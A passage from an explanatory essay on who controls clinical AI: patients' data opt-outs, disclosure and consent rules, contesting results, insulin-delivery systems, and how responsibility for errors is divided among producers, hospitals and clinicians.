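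Giving each relative a veto would not work, because one distant cousin could stop a woman from joining a study of her own disease. The EHDS lets countries set stricter safeguards for genetic data, which protects relatives without asking them. Individual co-management is of little help here, which is probably the best argument for making some decisions about data collectively.

### Getting data out of a trained model

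A hospital can delete a patient's record from a database, but a trained model does not store records separately. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers slightly for each record, so no part of the model corresponds to a single patient. ZME Science reports that an individual's record cannot be removed from a model like Foresight after training.

If a patient withdraws her data after a model has been trained on it, the developer can train the model again without her record. This is expensive, and few developers would do it for one patient. A cheaper method is to divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their outputs. The developer then retrains only the model that used her data, at about a twentieth of the cost. But the developer has to plan for this from the start, and the combined models may be less accurate than a single one. Other methods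 adjust a finished model and are meant to make it behave as if it had been trained without the record, but it is difficult to verify that they have worked.

For now, patients can control the use of their data in most models only before training begins. Developers could make this easier by announcing a training run a few months ahead, accepting opt-outs until a fixed date, and accepting them again before each new version.

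### Acting together

Doctors' organisations, rather than individual patients, stopped Foresight, because GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records and the organisations could speak for thousands of practices. Patients have also tried to gain influence through numbers. By September 2026, 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the Palantir platform, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026).

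Objections under the EU or UK General Data Protection Regulation are weaker than an EHDS opt-out. Objectors generally have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the organisation may continue using the data if it has compelling grounds. In November, the government confirmed that Palantir would stay until 2029. Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) called this a "missed opportunity", although the contract now ends in March 2029. The campaign may have influenced that date, but it did not get patients a way to opt out of the platform.

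Patients would have more influence if they helped decide who may use their data. The EHDS requires the national bodies that grant permits to cooperate with patients' representatives, but does not specify how. A country could satisfy this requirement with an annual meeting, or it could give patients seats on the committee that decides which companies may train AI on the nation's scans.

### Whether control over data is control over the AI

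If a patient keeps her record out of Foresight before training begins, the model learns from one person fewer out of 57 million and makes practically the same predictions. If her hospital uses the model, those include predictions about her, and she would have to refuse that use separately. Her control over her data does not make her an agent in control of the AI, because the AI does not respond to her reasons.

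Restricting access to a record can change the AI's output, and not always to the patient's benefit. Under the EHDS, a man could hide his psychiatric prescriptions from other doctors, who would not be told that anything was missing. A program that checks for dangerous drug combinations might then check an incomplete list and report no danger. The law requires that patients be warned that restrictions may affect their care, but few would foresee this effect.

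People may also care more about human oversight of AI than about control over their data. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, sorted 6,514 posts about such concerns from 14 medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight was the main topic of 31.6% of them, model training of 13.1%, and the sharing of data with third parties of about 0.5%. Many of these communities are for health workers, and a rarely discussed problem can still be serious. But even a perfect opt-out would probably not address the most common concern in these posts.

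The second half of the proposal, on managing processes, comes closer to that worry. A hospital could, for example, give five patients votes on the committee that chooses the threshold for its sepsis alarm. They would see how many cases each setting misses and how many false alarms it causes, and they could ask for a review when the figures change. If the committee could not ignore their votes, these patients would be more than advisers. They would share control over kinds of cases, much as designers do, without needing to understand the code. However, they would have to be well enough to attend, and five people cannot speak for everyone on the wards.

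## Patients' control over their own care

Patients can influence how AI affects their own treatment without joining a hospital committee, though five patients with votes on one could change how a sepsis program is used for everyone on the wards. Patients have the least influence when they only know that a clinic uses AI. They have more when they can consent to its use, refuse it, contest a result or help to interpret one, and the most when they operate the system themselves.

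### Being told about the AI

Patients cannot object to AI if they do not know it is being used. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) warn in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* that hospitals could badly damage public trust if patients who did not want AI later discovered that it had been running in the background.

Ficuciello and colleagues think it may be essential to tell patients about the surgeon's power to override a partly autonomous robot before it is used in their operation, especially while the robot is new and nobody has reliable statistics on its behaviour. Patients may also need to know how it compares with human surgeons on bleeding, pain and recovery time. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest bringing in the engineer if the surgeon cannot answer a question about the robot.

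Telling a patient only that the surgeon can stop the robot could be misleading, because a less expert microsurgeon might be unable to finish the operation by hand. The patient should also hear what the surgeon could do after stopping the robot.

Some laws already require disclosure. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients if they use AI in a service or treatment, no later than the day it begins, except in an emergency. California has had a narrower rule since 2025, which requires clinics that send AI-written messages about a patient's health to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A clinic might therefore be able to leave out the notice even if a doctor only skimmed the draft.

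Under the EU's AI Act, people who deal directly with a chatbot must be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. From December 2027, deployers must also tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. This rule will cover software that sorts emergency patients but not most AI in medical devices, so it will not require a hospital to tell a patient that software read her scan.

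### Consent and refusal

Doctors need a patient's consent to treatment, but it is less clear when they need separate consent to use AI. A hospital patient might encounter a dozen AI programs in a day, and signing a consent form for each would not help her understand them. Separate consent makes more sense when the AI replaces a human or changes the risks of the treatment, as an autonomous surgical robot would.

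European data protection law takes a similar approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person. If such a decision uses health data, it generally requires the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The rule might cover an eye test that gives an all-clear without a doctor. It usually would not cover a program that advises a doctor, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a medical score that doctors almost always follow.

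In 2020, the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. One reason is that people often work out what they want in conversation with a doctor. Another is that AI can be biased and hard to understand. They also think patients may reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on healthcare and society. For this last reason, a patient could refuse a program even if it were more accurate than her doctor.

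Adults able to decide for themselves can generally refuse a treatment, but neither EU law nor American federal law gives them a general right to the same treatment without AI. Hospitals might object to the cost of providing it. Suppose a hospital reads 50,000 scans a year and patients refuse AI for 2% of them. If reading a scan without AI took five more minutes, those 1,000 scans would take radiologists about 83 extra hours a year, which a large hospital could probably manage. A refusal would be much harder to accommodate if the scanner itself used AI to produce the image.

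### Contesting a result

A patient who accepts the use of AI may still think it got something wrong. Ploug and Holm argue that to contest a diagnosis effectively, patients need information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work was divided between the system and the staff. They don't need to understand every calculation. A man whose scan came back clear might only need to know that the program misses one tumour in ten and that no radiologist looked at it.

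The obvious next step is a second opinion. It would be better if the second doctor read the scan before seeing the program's answer, because a doctor who sees the answer first may repeat it.

Patients' data are sometimes wrong. One participant in Richardson and colleagues' study had found procedures in her medical record that never took place. European law gives patients a right to have inaccurate data corrected. American patients can ask for an amendment, but the provider may refuse if it believes the record is accurate.

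Patients have a less consistent right to contest the result itself. Where European law allows a fully automated decision based on the patient's consent, the patient can demand that a human review it. Americans can appeal an insurer's refusal to pay and can usually then ask for an independent review. Germany gives patients a right to a second opinion before certain planned operations.

Martha's Rule, which hospitals in England began to introduce in 2024, lets patients and relatives who think someone is getting worse ask a different team for a rapid review. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after staff failed to act on her parents' concerns. The rule is not about AI, but it would work just as well if a sepsis program had wrongly given a patient a low score, because the patient's mother could ask for a review without knowing why the program was wrong.

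### Patients as "fellow workers"

Salloch and Eriksen (2024) think patients can do more than accept or challenge a finished result. In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, they describe co-managing data as a narrow task and argue that patients should help interpret what decision support systems produce. They take the term "fellow workers" from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant. On this view, people reason together only if they listen to one another, try to see the point of what others say and accept valid objections, whoever makes them.

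This requires more of doctors than ordinary shared decision-making, in which the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies preferences, because a patient who is a fellow worker can also be right about the facts. If a program attributes a woman's tiredness to depression, and she says it began the week she changed her blood-pressure tablets, she is offering evidence about the diagnosis.

Salloch and Eriksen's most practical claim is that patients' questions can counteract automation bias. Telling doctors about the bias has done little to reduce it, and letting them experience the software's failures helps mainly with the type of advice that failed. But people reason more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know which ones others will accept. A patient who asks "Why do you agree with it?" puts the doctor in that position. Salloch and Eriksen would combine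 such questions with a screen that shows the relevant data next to the recommendation.

Patients' questions could plausibly make doctors better at rejecting wrong AI outputs, but no trial is cited to show this. A doctor could also defend a wrong recommendation fluently enough to convince many patients. Some evidence suggests that lay people can judge AI outputs with help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a 2025 study of radiology reports, found that explanations could reduce people's errors even when the AI's recommendation was wrong, by prompting them to check their own thinking.

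Patients can also help decide what counts as a good explanation. In one user test that Salloch and Eriksen quote, a clinician doubted that patients could grasp the concept of uncertainty. Salloch and Eriksen point out that this is a factual claim that the designers could test by talking to patients. *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare*, a 2025 paper, similarly holds that patients' autonomy entitles them to take part in decisions that use machine learning.

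Salloch and Eriksen admit that their proposal is vague about how hospitals should put it into practice, which they say must depend on the patients and the treatment. No law requires doctors to interpret an AI's output together with patients. The closest requirement is in Britain, where doctors have had to discuss the risks that matter to the patient and any reasonable alternatives since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling.

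### When doctors discount what patients say

A doctor can invite questions and still not believe the patient. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that such disbelief can take away human control. Their argument rests on the tracking condition, which requires a system and its users to respond to the relevant reasons. Some of those reasons can come only from the patient. If doctors dismiss them because a score seems more objective, the system cannot respond to them.

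Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use the example of NarxCare, American software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids (strong painkillers). The company has not fully disclosed how it calculates the scores. According to research they cite, long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy can raise a patient's score because such journeys may be a sign of "doctor shopping", or collecting prescriptions from several doctors, but people in the countryside often have to travel far. In one study, 20% of the patients the software flagged for doctor shopping had cancer. A woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb, had to leave hospital after a high score, with no chance to explain. It later turned out that her record included her pet's medication.

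Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which a patient's reasons can get lost:

- Doctors treat the patient as a source of data, such as test results and scores, and not as someone who knows things.
- Patients whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve lose confidence in their ability to explain what is wrong.
- Patients who could explain it choose not to, because they expect nobody to take it seriously.

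The evidence is strongest for the first of these. In surveys and interviews, clinicians said they often cut conversations short after a worrying result from a prescription database, and that they declined to prescribe to new patients unless they could verify an acute condition. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio infer the other two mainly from research on other forms of injustice. They also accept that a patient's account matters less for some uses of AI, such as reading scans.

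Doctors should not automatically believe every patient who asks for opioids, since some are addicted and may lie, but they need to hear a patient's explanation before they can judge it. The woman with endometriosis could have cleared up the mistake in a minute if someone had asked her about the unfamiliar drug.

Doctors can lose control here too. A doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score may fear prosecution or losing their licence, so following the score is safer for them. Inviting patients to take part would not remove this pressure. A clinic could require doctors to record the patient's explanation before acting on a high score, but it would also have to defend doctors who found the explanation convincing.

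### Patients who operate the system

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. Too much injected insulin can make them lose consciousness, while too little can poison the blood with acids called ketones. Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a program that adjusts the dose, typically every five minutes. Patients may set a glucose target, enter meals, respond to alarms and override the program.

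The open-source versions of these programs do not use machine learning, according to Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) in *Fully closed-loop systems*, so they are not AI in the usual sense. They still raise the question of who is in control when software acts on a patient's body hundreds of times a day. Lal and colleagues describe how patients have less to do as the system does more.

| System | What it does | What the patient still handles |
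|---|---|---|
| Pump with sensor | Shows glucose continuously | All insulin decisions |
| Low-glucose suspend | Also stops insulin when glucose is low or about to be | High glucose, meals, exercise, faults |
| Hybrid closed loop | Also gives more insulin when glucose is high | Announcing meals and exercise, illness, faults |
| No meal announcements | Also deals with meals | Exercise, illness, faults |
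| No announcements | Also deals with exercise, stress and illness | Faults |
| Fully closed loop | Runs for days without attention | Occasional faults |

Most people who use automated insulin delivery have a hybrid system. They estimate the carbohydrate in a meal and enter it, and the program suggests or gives a dose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a July 2026 review, notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrate or forget to enter it, which worsens their glucose levels after eating.

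No law gives patients a general right to operate their own treatment. But in 2023, England's medicines adviser, NICE, recommended hybrid closed-loop insulin systems for many people with type 1 diabetes, and the NHS is introducing them over five years.

People with diabetes and their families wrote the first open-source programs for automated insulin delivery years before anyone could buy a commercial one, under the slogan "We are not waiting". Because the programs are open-source, anyone can read and change the code. When users wanted better control after meals, the community added a feature that detects the rise in glucose from a meal nobody has entered and responds with small, rapid doses of insulin. The FDA has since cleared one program from this community, Tidepool Loop.

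### What the insulin trials found

Trials usually measure time in range, the percentage of time that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre). *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the CREATE trial, which assigned 97 children and adults to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor with no automatic dosing. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose or developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

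Results outside trials were more modest. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) followed 558 people who had started using the open-source system Loop by themselves or with help from other users. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. These users had good glucose control at the start, so they had less room to improve and were probably more skilled than the average patient.

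Commercial systems help people who could not build their own. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial with 102 children under six, in which a hybrid system kept glucose in the target range for about three more hours a day. Parents operate the system for children that young. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials and found that time in range rose by about 22 percentage points.

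These trials mostly compare patients helped by a program with patients who have less help or none. They are good evidence for sharing the work with software, but they don't show that giving patients more control improves their health. Two trials of an open-source system without meal announcements come closer to testing whether it does.

In the first trial, which Lal and colleagues summarise, 16 adolescents at a camp spent three days entering exact carbohydrate amounts, three days describing their meals roughly, and three days not announcing meals at all. Average time in range stayed between about 80% and 83%, but the trial was too small to detect modest differences. In the second, CLOSE-IT, adults announced their meals for 12 weeks, and then half of them stopped for another 12. Those who stopped ended with 66% of their time in range, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted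 difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, but the true effect of stopping could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about an hour and a half a day to a small gain.

Patients on this system can therefore give up one of their most tiresome tasks with little apparent downside. Commercial producers are moving in the same direction. A first trial of Medtronic's MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults suggests that it may keep glucose on target without meal announcements (Bellini, 2026, in *Diabetes Dialogue*). The charity Breakthrough T1D has updated its framework for fully automatic systems (Isaacs, 2026, in the same series). The framework allows for people who may still want to dose for meals themselves, according to HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026).

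### Whether insulin users are in control

A trained user of a hybrid system nearly meets the full definition of an agent in control. The pump responds to her reasons. For example, if she plans to go running, she can raise her glucose target beforehand. She sees a new reading every few minutes and can stop the insulin in time to prevent harm. If she understands what the pump can do and that she has to deal with its failures, she also meets the tracing condition.

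Insulin dosing is unusually well suited to patient control. A patient gets nearly 300 glucose readings a day and can learn within hours whether a decision was good, whereas someone who overrules an AI program's advice about cancer may wait years to find out. Patients also know things their doctors don't, such as what they are about to eat.

The producer still limits what patients can adjust. In *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, users of the commercial Omnipod 5 could choose a glucose target between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre. Children spent 71% of their time in range at a target of 110 and 62% at 130, which suggests that the choice matters, although families had picked the lower target themselves, so those children may have differed in other ways. Many commercial algorithms are trade secrets, and users who want the program to react differently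 to breakfast may have no way to change it.

Open-source users can change much more. They can adjust the program's settings in detail and decide at each meal how much to leave to it. Those who write code for other users also decide how the program handles whole kinds of cases, as a company's designers do. Open-source users also take on work that a company would otherwise do. They have no dedicated support line, few doctors know how to adjust the settings, and most of the programs lack regulatory approval. Lal and colleagues think technical skill matters less than having the time to set up the system and being able to make an informed decision about doing so. Many people without a technical background have built one.

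Patients do not lose control by choosing to announce fewer meals, as long as they can start again. But if the system rarely requires input, they may forget the remaining tasks, such as announcing exercise in advance. They may also avoid exercise because it is now the only thing that requires extra work. Someone who has not calculated a dose for years might struggle when the pump fails.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

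Many patients now consult AI without involving a clinic. In *Include patient users in governing AI* (2024), the patient advocate Dave deBronkart argues that discussions of medical AI leave out what patients and carers do with it outside the health system. He argues that nobody can govern AI wisely while overlooking these patients and carers.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash decides when to ask, what to tell it and whether to follow the advice. Most patients have less freedom than this with a hospital's AI program. But insulin users have had training, and a sensor shows them the effects of each decision, whereas a chatbot user may leave out a crucial symptom and get no warning that the answer is wrong.

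Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group who used whatever they would normally use at home. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. But a more accurate model would not solve the problem if people still left out important facts or misunderstood the reply.

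A chatbot cannot change a patient's treatment at a hospital. It may help the patient prepare questions or find an error in their record, which would make them better able to contest a result or interpret it with a doctor. Whether this changes their care depends on the doctor's willingness to listen.

### The case for leaving it to clinicians

Patients are often too ill to take on any of this. A man with sepsis may be confused, and someone just diagnosed with cancer may not take in an explanation of error rates. Most patients also know far less medicine than their doctors. Patients with the most time, education and confidence would probably use a right to contest the most, so it could widen the gap between them and other patients.

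Patients can also benefit from having less to do. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis, with an average age of 68, used a fully automatic insulin system. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time, compared with 38% on their usual treatment. Most said they spent less time managing their diabetes and would recommend the system.

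Patients expect clinicians to protect them. Richardson and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 87 American patients between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants were hopeful about AI but wanted their doctors to check it and have the final say on treatment. One said the doctor always has a duty to check because "you're his responsibility". Most did not want AI to act autonomously in a clinic.

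The same people also wanted to choose whether doctors used AI in their care, to opt out if they felt strongly, and to dispute and correct its recommendations. Patients can want these choices and still expect doctors to oversee the AI.

The focus groups took place before ChatGPT, and nobody in them reported experiencing AI in their care. About 93% of participants were white and nearly half had worked in healthcare or health science, so the results may not represent other patients well. But later studies found similar views. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (Gundlack, 2025), a German study of mostly chronically ill people, found that most held doctors responsible for decisions that involve AI. Kuo and colleagues include a study of 50 Australian women who broadly accepted AI in breast screening if humans stayed involved and the AI performed well. Kuo and colleagues also found that patients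 were under-represented in research on diagnostic AI.

A survey of about 2,000 American adults in 2023 suggests that this reliance on clinicians has limits. Nearly two thirds said it was very important to know when AI played a part in their care, and a similar share had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who want their own doctor to protect them may therefore still want some protection against irresponsible use of AI by the organisation the doctor works for.

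Although these are strong reasons not to make patients responsible for checking AI, they do little to justify preventing patients from checking it. A relative could ask for a review on behalf of the man with sepsis. Doctors often miss an AI's errors, so patients who expect their doctor to catch every mistake may overestimate how well they are protected.

### Whether control brings duties

Salloch and Eriksen argue that sharing control with patients, as they propose, would not make patients more liable when something goes wrong. They rely on the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between treating someone as answerable, meaning able to respond to reasons, and holding them accountable, which for Watson includes sanctions. For example, a doctor can ask a patient how she interprets a result without making her liable for a wrong diagnosis.

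This reply works for most of the roles. When patients have a right to be informed, to refuse or to get a second opinion, the matching duties fall on other people, who must inform them, respect the refusal or review the case. If a patient asks no questions and the doctor follows a wrong recommendation, it would be absurd to blame the patient, who had neither the training nor the job of checking it. A patient who lies to a prescribing chatbot to get a drug deserves blame for the lie, whether or not patients have a right to contest the result.

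The reply is less convincing for patients who operate a system. If a man ignores his pump's alarms all day and ends up in hospital, his choices contributed to it. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he could reasonably have done. Someone who has answered alarms every night for ten years may be exhausted. People are generally entitled to take risks with their own health that they may not take with anyone else's. The producer also has a duty to design the pump to cope with mistakes as far as possible, because it knows that users forget meals and misjudge carbohydrates.

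Patients have duties when their decisions endanger others. The parents of a three-year-old with an insulin pump must respond to its alarms, because the child cannot. In Britain, drivers who use insulin must check their glucose no more than two hours before they set off and every two hours on a long journey. A woman who skips the check and passes out at the wheel is to blame for the crash. Her blame does not come from her right to run her own pump, because she would have had the same duty if she had injected her insulin by hand.

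## Why control is described as shared, and how duties are divided

Most duties around clinical AI involve several people, though some fall to one person, such as a driver who uses insulin and has to check her own glucose. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that because a surgical robot has no moral duties and nobody can sensibly blame or punish it, humans have to oversee it and prevent the harm it could do. They want to distribute these duties "in accordance with their respective competences and professional roles" among doctors, other medical staff, institutions, insurers, engineers, producers and designers. Their list does not include patients or regulators.

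The list covers only duties, so being on it does not mean that a person shares control of the robot. A night nurse may have a duty without control if she has orders to watch a program that adjusts a patient's drip, but no password to stop it. A technician could stop the program by shutting down its server, but nobody has asked him to watch it, and he would not recognise a dangerous dose. Liability insurers are also on the list, and they cannot stop a wrong order.

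A duty gives someone a claim to the control needed to carry it out. If the hospital expects the nurse to prevent overdoses, it owes her the password she needs to do so. The list therefore identifies people who need some control, but it doesn't show whether they have it.

### Why nobody can do it alone

The case for sharing control is that no single person has everything it requires. Engineers may know where a program fails but never meet a patient. Managers can withdraw the program but usually cannot tell good output from bad. The doctor is present when the program is used in a patient's care, but did not build it and cannot change it.

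Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss the AI Clinician, an experimental program for sepsis that researchers at Imperial College London had tested only on past records. It uses 48 items from a patient's electronic record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour period. A doctor would decide whether to follow each recommendation.

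Some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the program might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with fluid. A doctor would notice this, but might not know that the program uses only the patient's present state, which could lead it to recommend sudden changes in dose that doctors normally avoid. A designer would know about that limitation. Together, they could prevent both mistakes, but only if each told the other what they knew.

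Control therefore depends on whether people's contributions fit together. The tracing condition limits how finely they can divide control, because at least one person must meet all of that condition.

People use "shared control" for two different arrangements. In many hospitals, two nurses check each bag of blood before a transfusion, and either can stop it. They control the same thing, so one can catch the other's mistake. When a producer sets an AI tool's alarm threshold and a hospital chooses which wards use the tool, they control different things, and a sensible choice of wards does not correct a bad threshold. Control of clinical AI is mostly of this second kind, so involving more people does not necessarily add a check.

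### Four principles for dividing duties

Competence and role are a reasonable basis for dividing duties, but people can still disagree about who should do what. They could also divide duties by who can prevent harm, who contributes to it, or who benefits from the system.

| Principle | Who should have the duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Whoever has the knowledge and skill to do it well | People could avoid duties by staying ignorant |
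| Ability to prevent harm | Whoever can prevent it most reliably at a reasonable cost | Capable people may end up doing everyone's work |
| Contribution | Whoever helps to cause the harm | This may be unclear until the harm has happened |
| Benefit | Whoever gains from using the system | Those who gain most may know least |

Vaidya reported that hospital and doctors' groups told the FDA that the makers of generative AI devices are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument assigns the duty to whoever is most competent to carry it out. But a hospital that replaced its scanners last week knows about the change when the maker may not, so the hospital is better able to prevent any harm that results.

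Contribution and ability to prevent harm can also conflict. Suppose a radiologist discovers a fault in a program that her hospital does not use. She did nothing to cause the fault, so the contribution principle gives her no duty. But she could protect thousands of patients by sending one email, and failing to send it would be hard to defend.

Dividing the task resolves other conflicts. A small clinic that is paid per scan, for example, benefits from a program but has nobody who can test it. The clinic could pay for the test and the producer could carry it out.

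Competence needs the most care as a basis for assigning duties. A producer that has never tested its program on children does not know how well it works for them, but that ignorance should not excuse it from a duty. Considering roles helps, because a company that chooses to sell a diagnostic product takes on a duty to find out how well it works. Roles also make clear what people can leave to others. A radiologist who had to check the engineers' work as well as the scans would probably do both badly.

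### A missed lung nodule

This invented case shows how the four principles apply to a single mistake. A hospital uses a program that marks possible nodules on chest CT scans. Nodules are small lumps, and some are early cancers. The producer tested the program on three makes of scanner and knew it had never tested a fourth. An appendix to the manual lists the three makes but contains no warning about others.

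A year later, the hospital buys a scanner of the fourth make and connects the program without testing it. Radiologists have about 40 seconds for each scan that the program marks as clear. The program misses a nodule in a 58-year-old woman's lung, and so does the radiologist. She receives a letter saying her lungs look normal. Nobody tells her that software helped read the scan. Fourteen months later, she has advanced cancer.

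The technical part of the story is realistic. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* warns that differences in cameras and image quality can alter an eye-screening program's performance after a clinic starts using it.

Everyone involved could have done something beforehand, though some steps would have taken much more work than others. CT files normally record the make of the scanner, so the producer could have added a few lines of code to make the program reject scans from untested machines. The hospital could have run the program in the background on the new scanner's first 300 scans while radiologists read them without its help. If 30 of these scans showed nodules and the program found only 15, compared with 27 out of 30 on the old scanners, the problem would have been obvious. At five extra minutes a scan, the test would have taken 25 hours of radiologists' time.

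The radiologist could have spent those five extra minutes on every scan marked as clear. With 40 such scans a day, this would have taken more than three hours, which the hospital had not given her. The patient could have done very little. If she had known about the software, she might have asked how carefully a doctor had read the scan.

| Principle | Duties before the scan | Blame afterwards |
|---|---|---|
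| Competence | The producer finds and explains the program's limits, the hospital checks new equipment against them, and the radiologist reads the scans | Mainly the producer, which knew of the limit. The radiologist only if a competent colleague would have seen the nodule in 40 seconds |
| Ability to prevent harm | The producer blocks untested scanners. The hospital tests the new one and gives radiologists enough time | The producer and the hospital, which both had cheap and effective precautions available |
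| Contribution | All three make their own part safe | All three, because the nodule would probably have come to light if any of them had acted differently |
| Benefit | The producer and the hospital pay for testing and monitoring | Nobody on this ground alone, though those who profited may owe compensation |

Judging responsibility by contribution identifies three parties but does not rank them. It can also make the radiologist look most at fault, because her mistake came last and is the easiest to see. Benefit is a poor guide to blame, since there is nothing wrong with gaining from a useful program. Taken literally, the benefit criterion would even give duties to patients, who gain from faster scans.

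The ability to prevent harm is the best starting point for assigning duties because it directs attention to what would have saved the patient. Who does the work can then depend on who is competent to do it, and who pays for it can depend on who benefits. To be blamed, a person must also have contributed to the harm by failing in a duty without a good excuse.

By that test, the producer deserves the most blame, because it knew of the limit, had at least a year to act and could have solved the problem cheaply. The hospital deserves blame too, and cannot claim it didn't know, because the list of scanners was in its own manual. The radiologist deserves little or none if she had complained about the 40 seconds, and somewhat more if she had accepted them for months without complaining. The patient deserves none, and the hospital also wronged her by not telling her about the software, even if knowing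 about it would have changed nothing.

One party's blame does not reduce another's. If investigators discover that the hospital's purchasing manager also ignored a warning, the producer is still just as much at fault. Compensation is different, because a court has a fixed sum to divide.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The main objection to sharing duties is that no one may take responsibility for them. In the lung nodule case, the producer might have assumed that hospitals test new scanners, the hospital might have assumed that the program's approval covered them, and the radiologist might have assumed that someone had checked. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible.

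Overseers can have the same difficulty, which Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, call the problem of many eyes. The producer might answer to a device regulator, the hospital to a health inspectorate and the radiologist to a licensing board. Each could find only a minor failing in its own area. Bagave and colleagues point out that no governing body oversees the whole chain, from collecting the data to treating the patient.

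In a responsibility gap, nobody is at fault. This differs from the problem of many hands, where there are faults but it is hard to say whose they are. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a machine that learns may do things nobody could have foreseen or controlled, so nobody deserves blame for them. The lung nodule case is not a responsibility gap, because it has at least two clear faults.

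Habli and colleagues come close to saying that clinical AI always creates a gap in moral responsibility. Responsibility traditionally requires control over a decision and sufficient understanding of it, and in their view nobody "robustly" meets these conditions for the decisions of an AI system. Doctors cannot change how the system reaches a recommendation, and often cannot find out how it did. Designers cannot specify everything that matters in a hospital, and safety engineers can neither fully assess nor fully reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues accept that doctors do meet the conditions for the final choice of whether to follow the recommendation. But workload and growing reliance on the software affect that choice too.

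This claim is convincing for a single recommendation but much weaker for decisions about how to build and use the program. Nobody at the producer could have known that the program would miss this woman's nodule. But the producer knew that it had not tested the scanner, and could have seen the danger without understanding any particular output. Habli and colleagues conclude that assessments of responsibility should include developers and safety engineers, and people should keep updating the safety case after a system goes into use. Both recommendations make sense even if true gaps are rare.

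Two papers from 2026 use the term "accountability vacuum" in slightly different ways. Agyei uses it for work that is unassigned or neglected. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, use it for a situation in which each group thinks responsibility lies with someone else. They interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI, and found that the interviewees disagreed about what makes a system "agentic". Technical developers tended to mean software that plans and uses tools, while clinicians often meant software that automates a fixed series of steps.

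Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion gives everyone an excuse. Developers can call their product a mere tool, hospitals can point to advertising that promised much more, and clinicians carry the liability either way. Responsibility then "effectively belongs to no one". The interviews they quote are better evidence that people disagree over words than that they pass on blame. The sample also included few frontline clinicians with little experience of AI, and few patients, hospital administrators or regulators. Still, one of their remedies, requiring companies to disclose how independently a system is designed to work, would be useful because buyers could compare the disclosure with the advertising.

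Other evidence suggests that people are unsure who is responsible. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, mentions a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, the people interviewed thought that someone was still responsible when AI was used, but that it was harder to tell who. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports that a British government commission also found that health professionals need clarity about their responsibilities.

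### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, someone usually gets the blame, and it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

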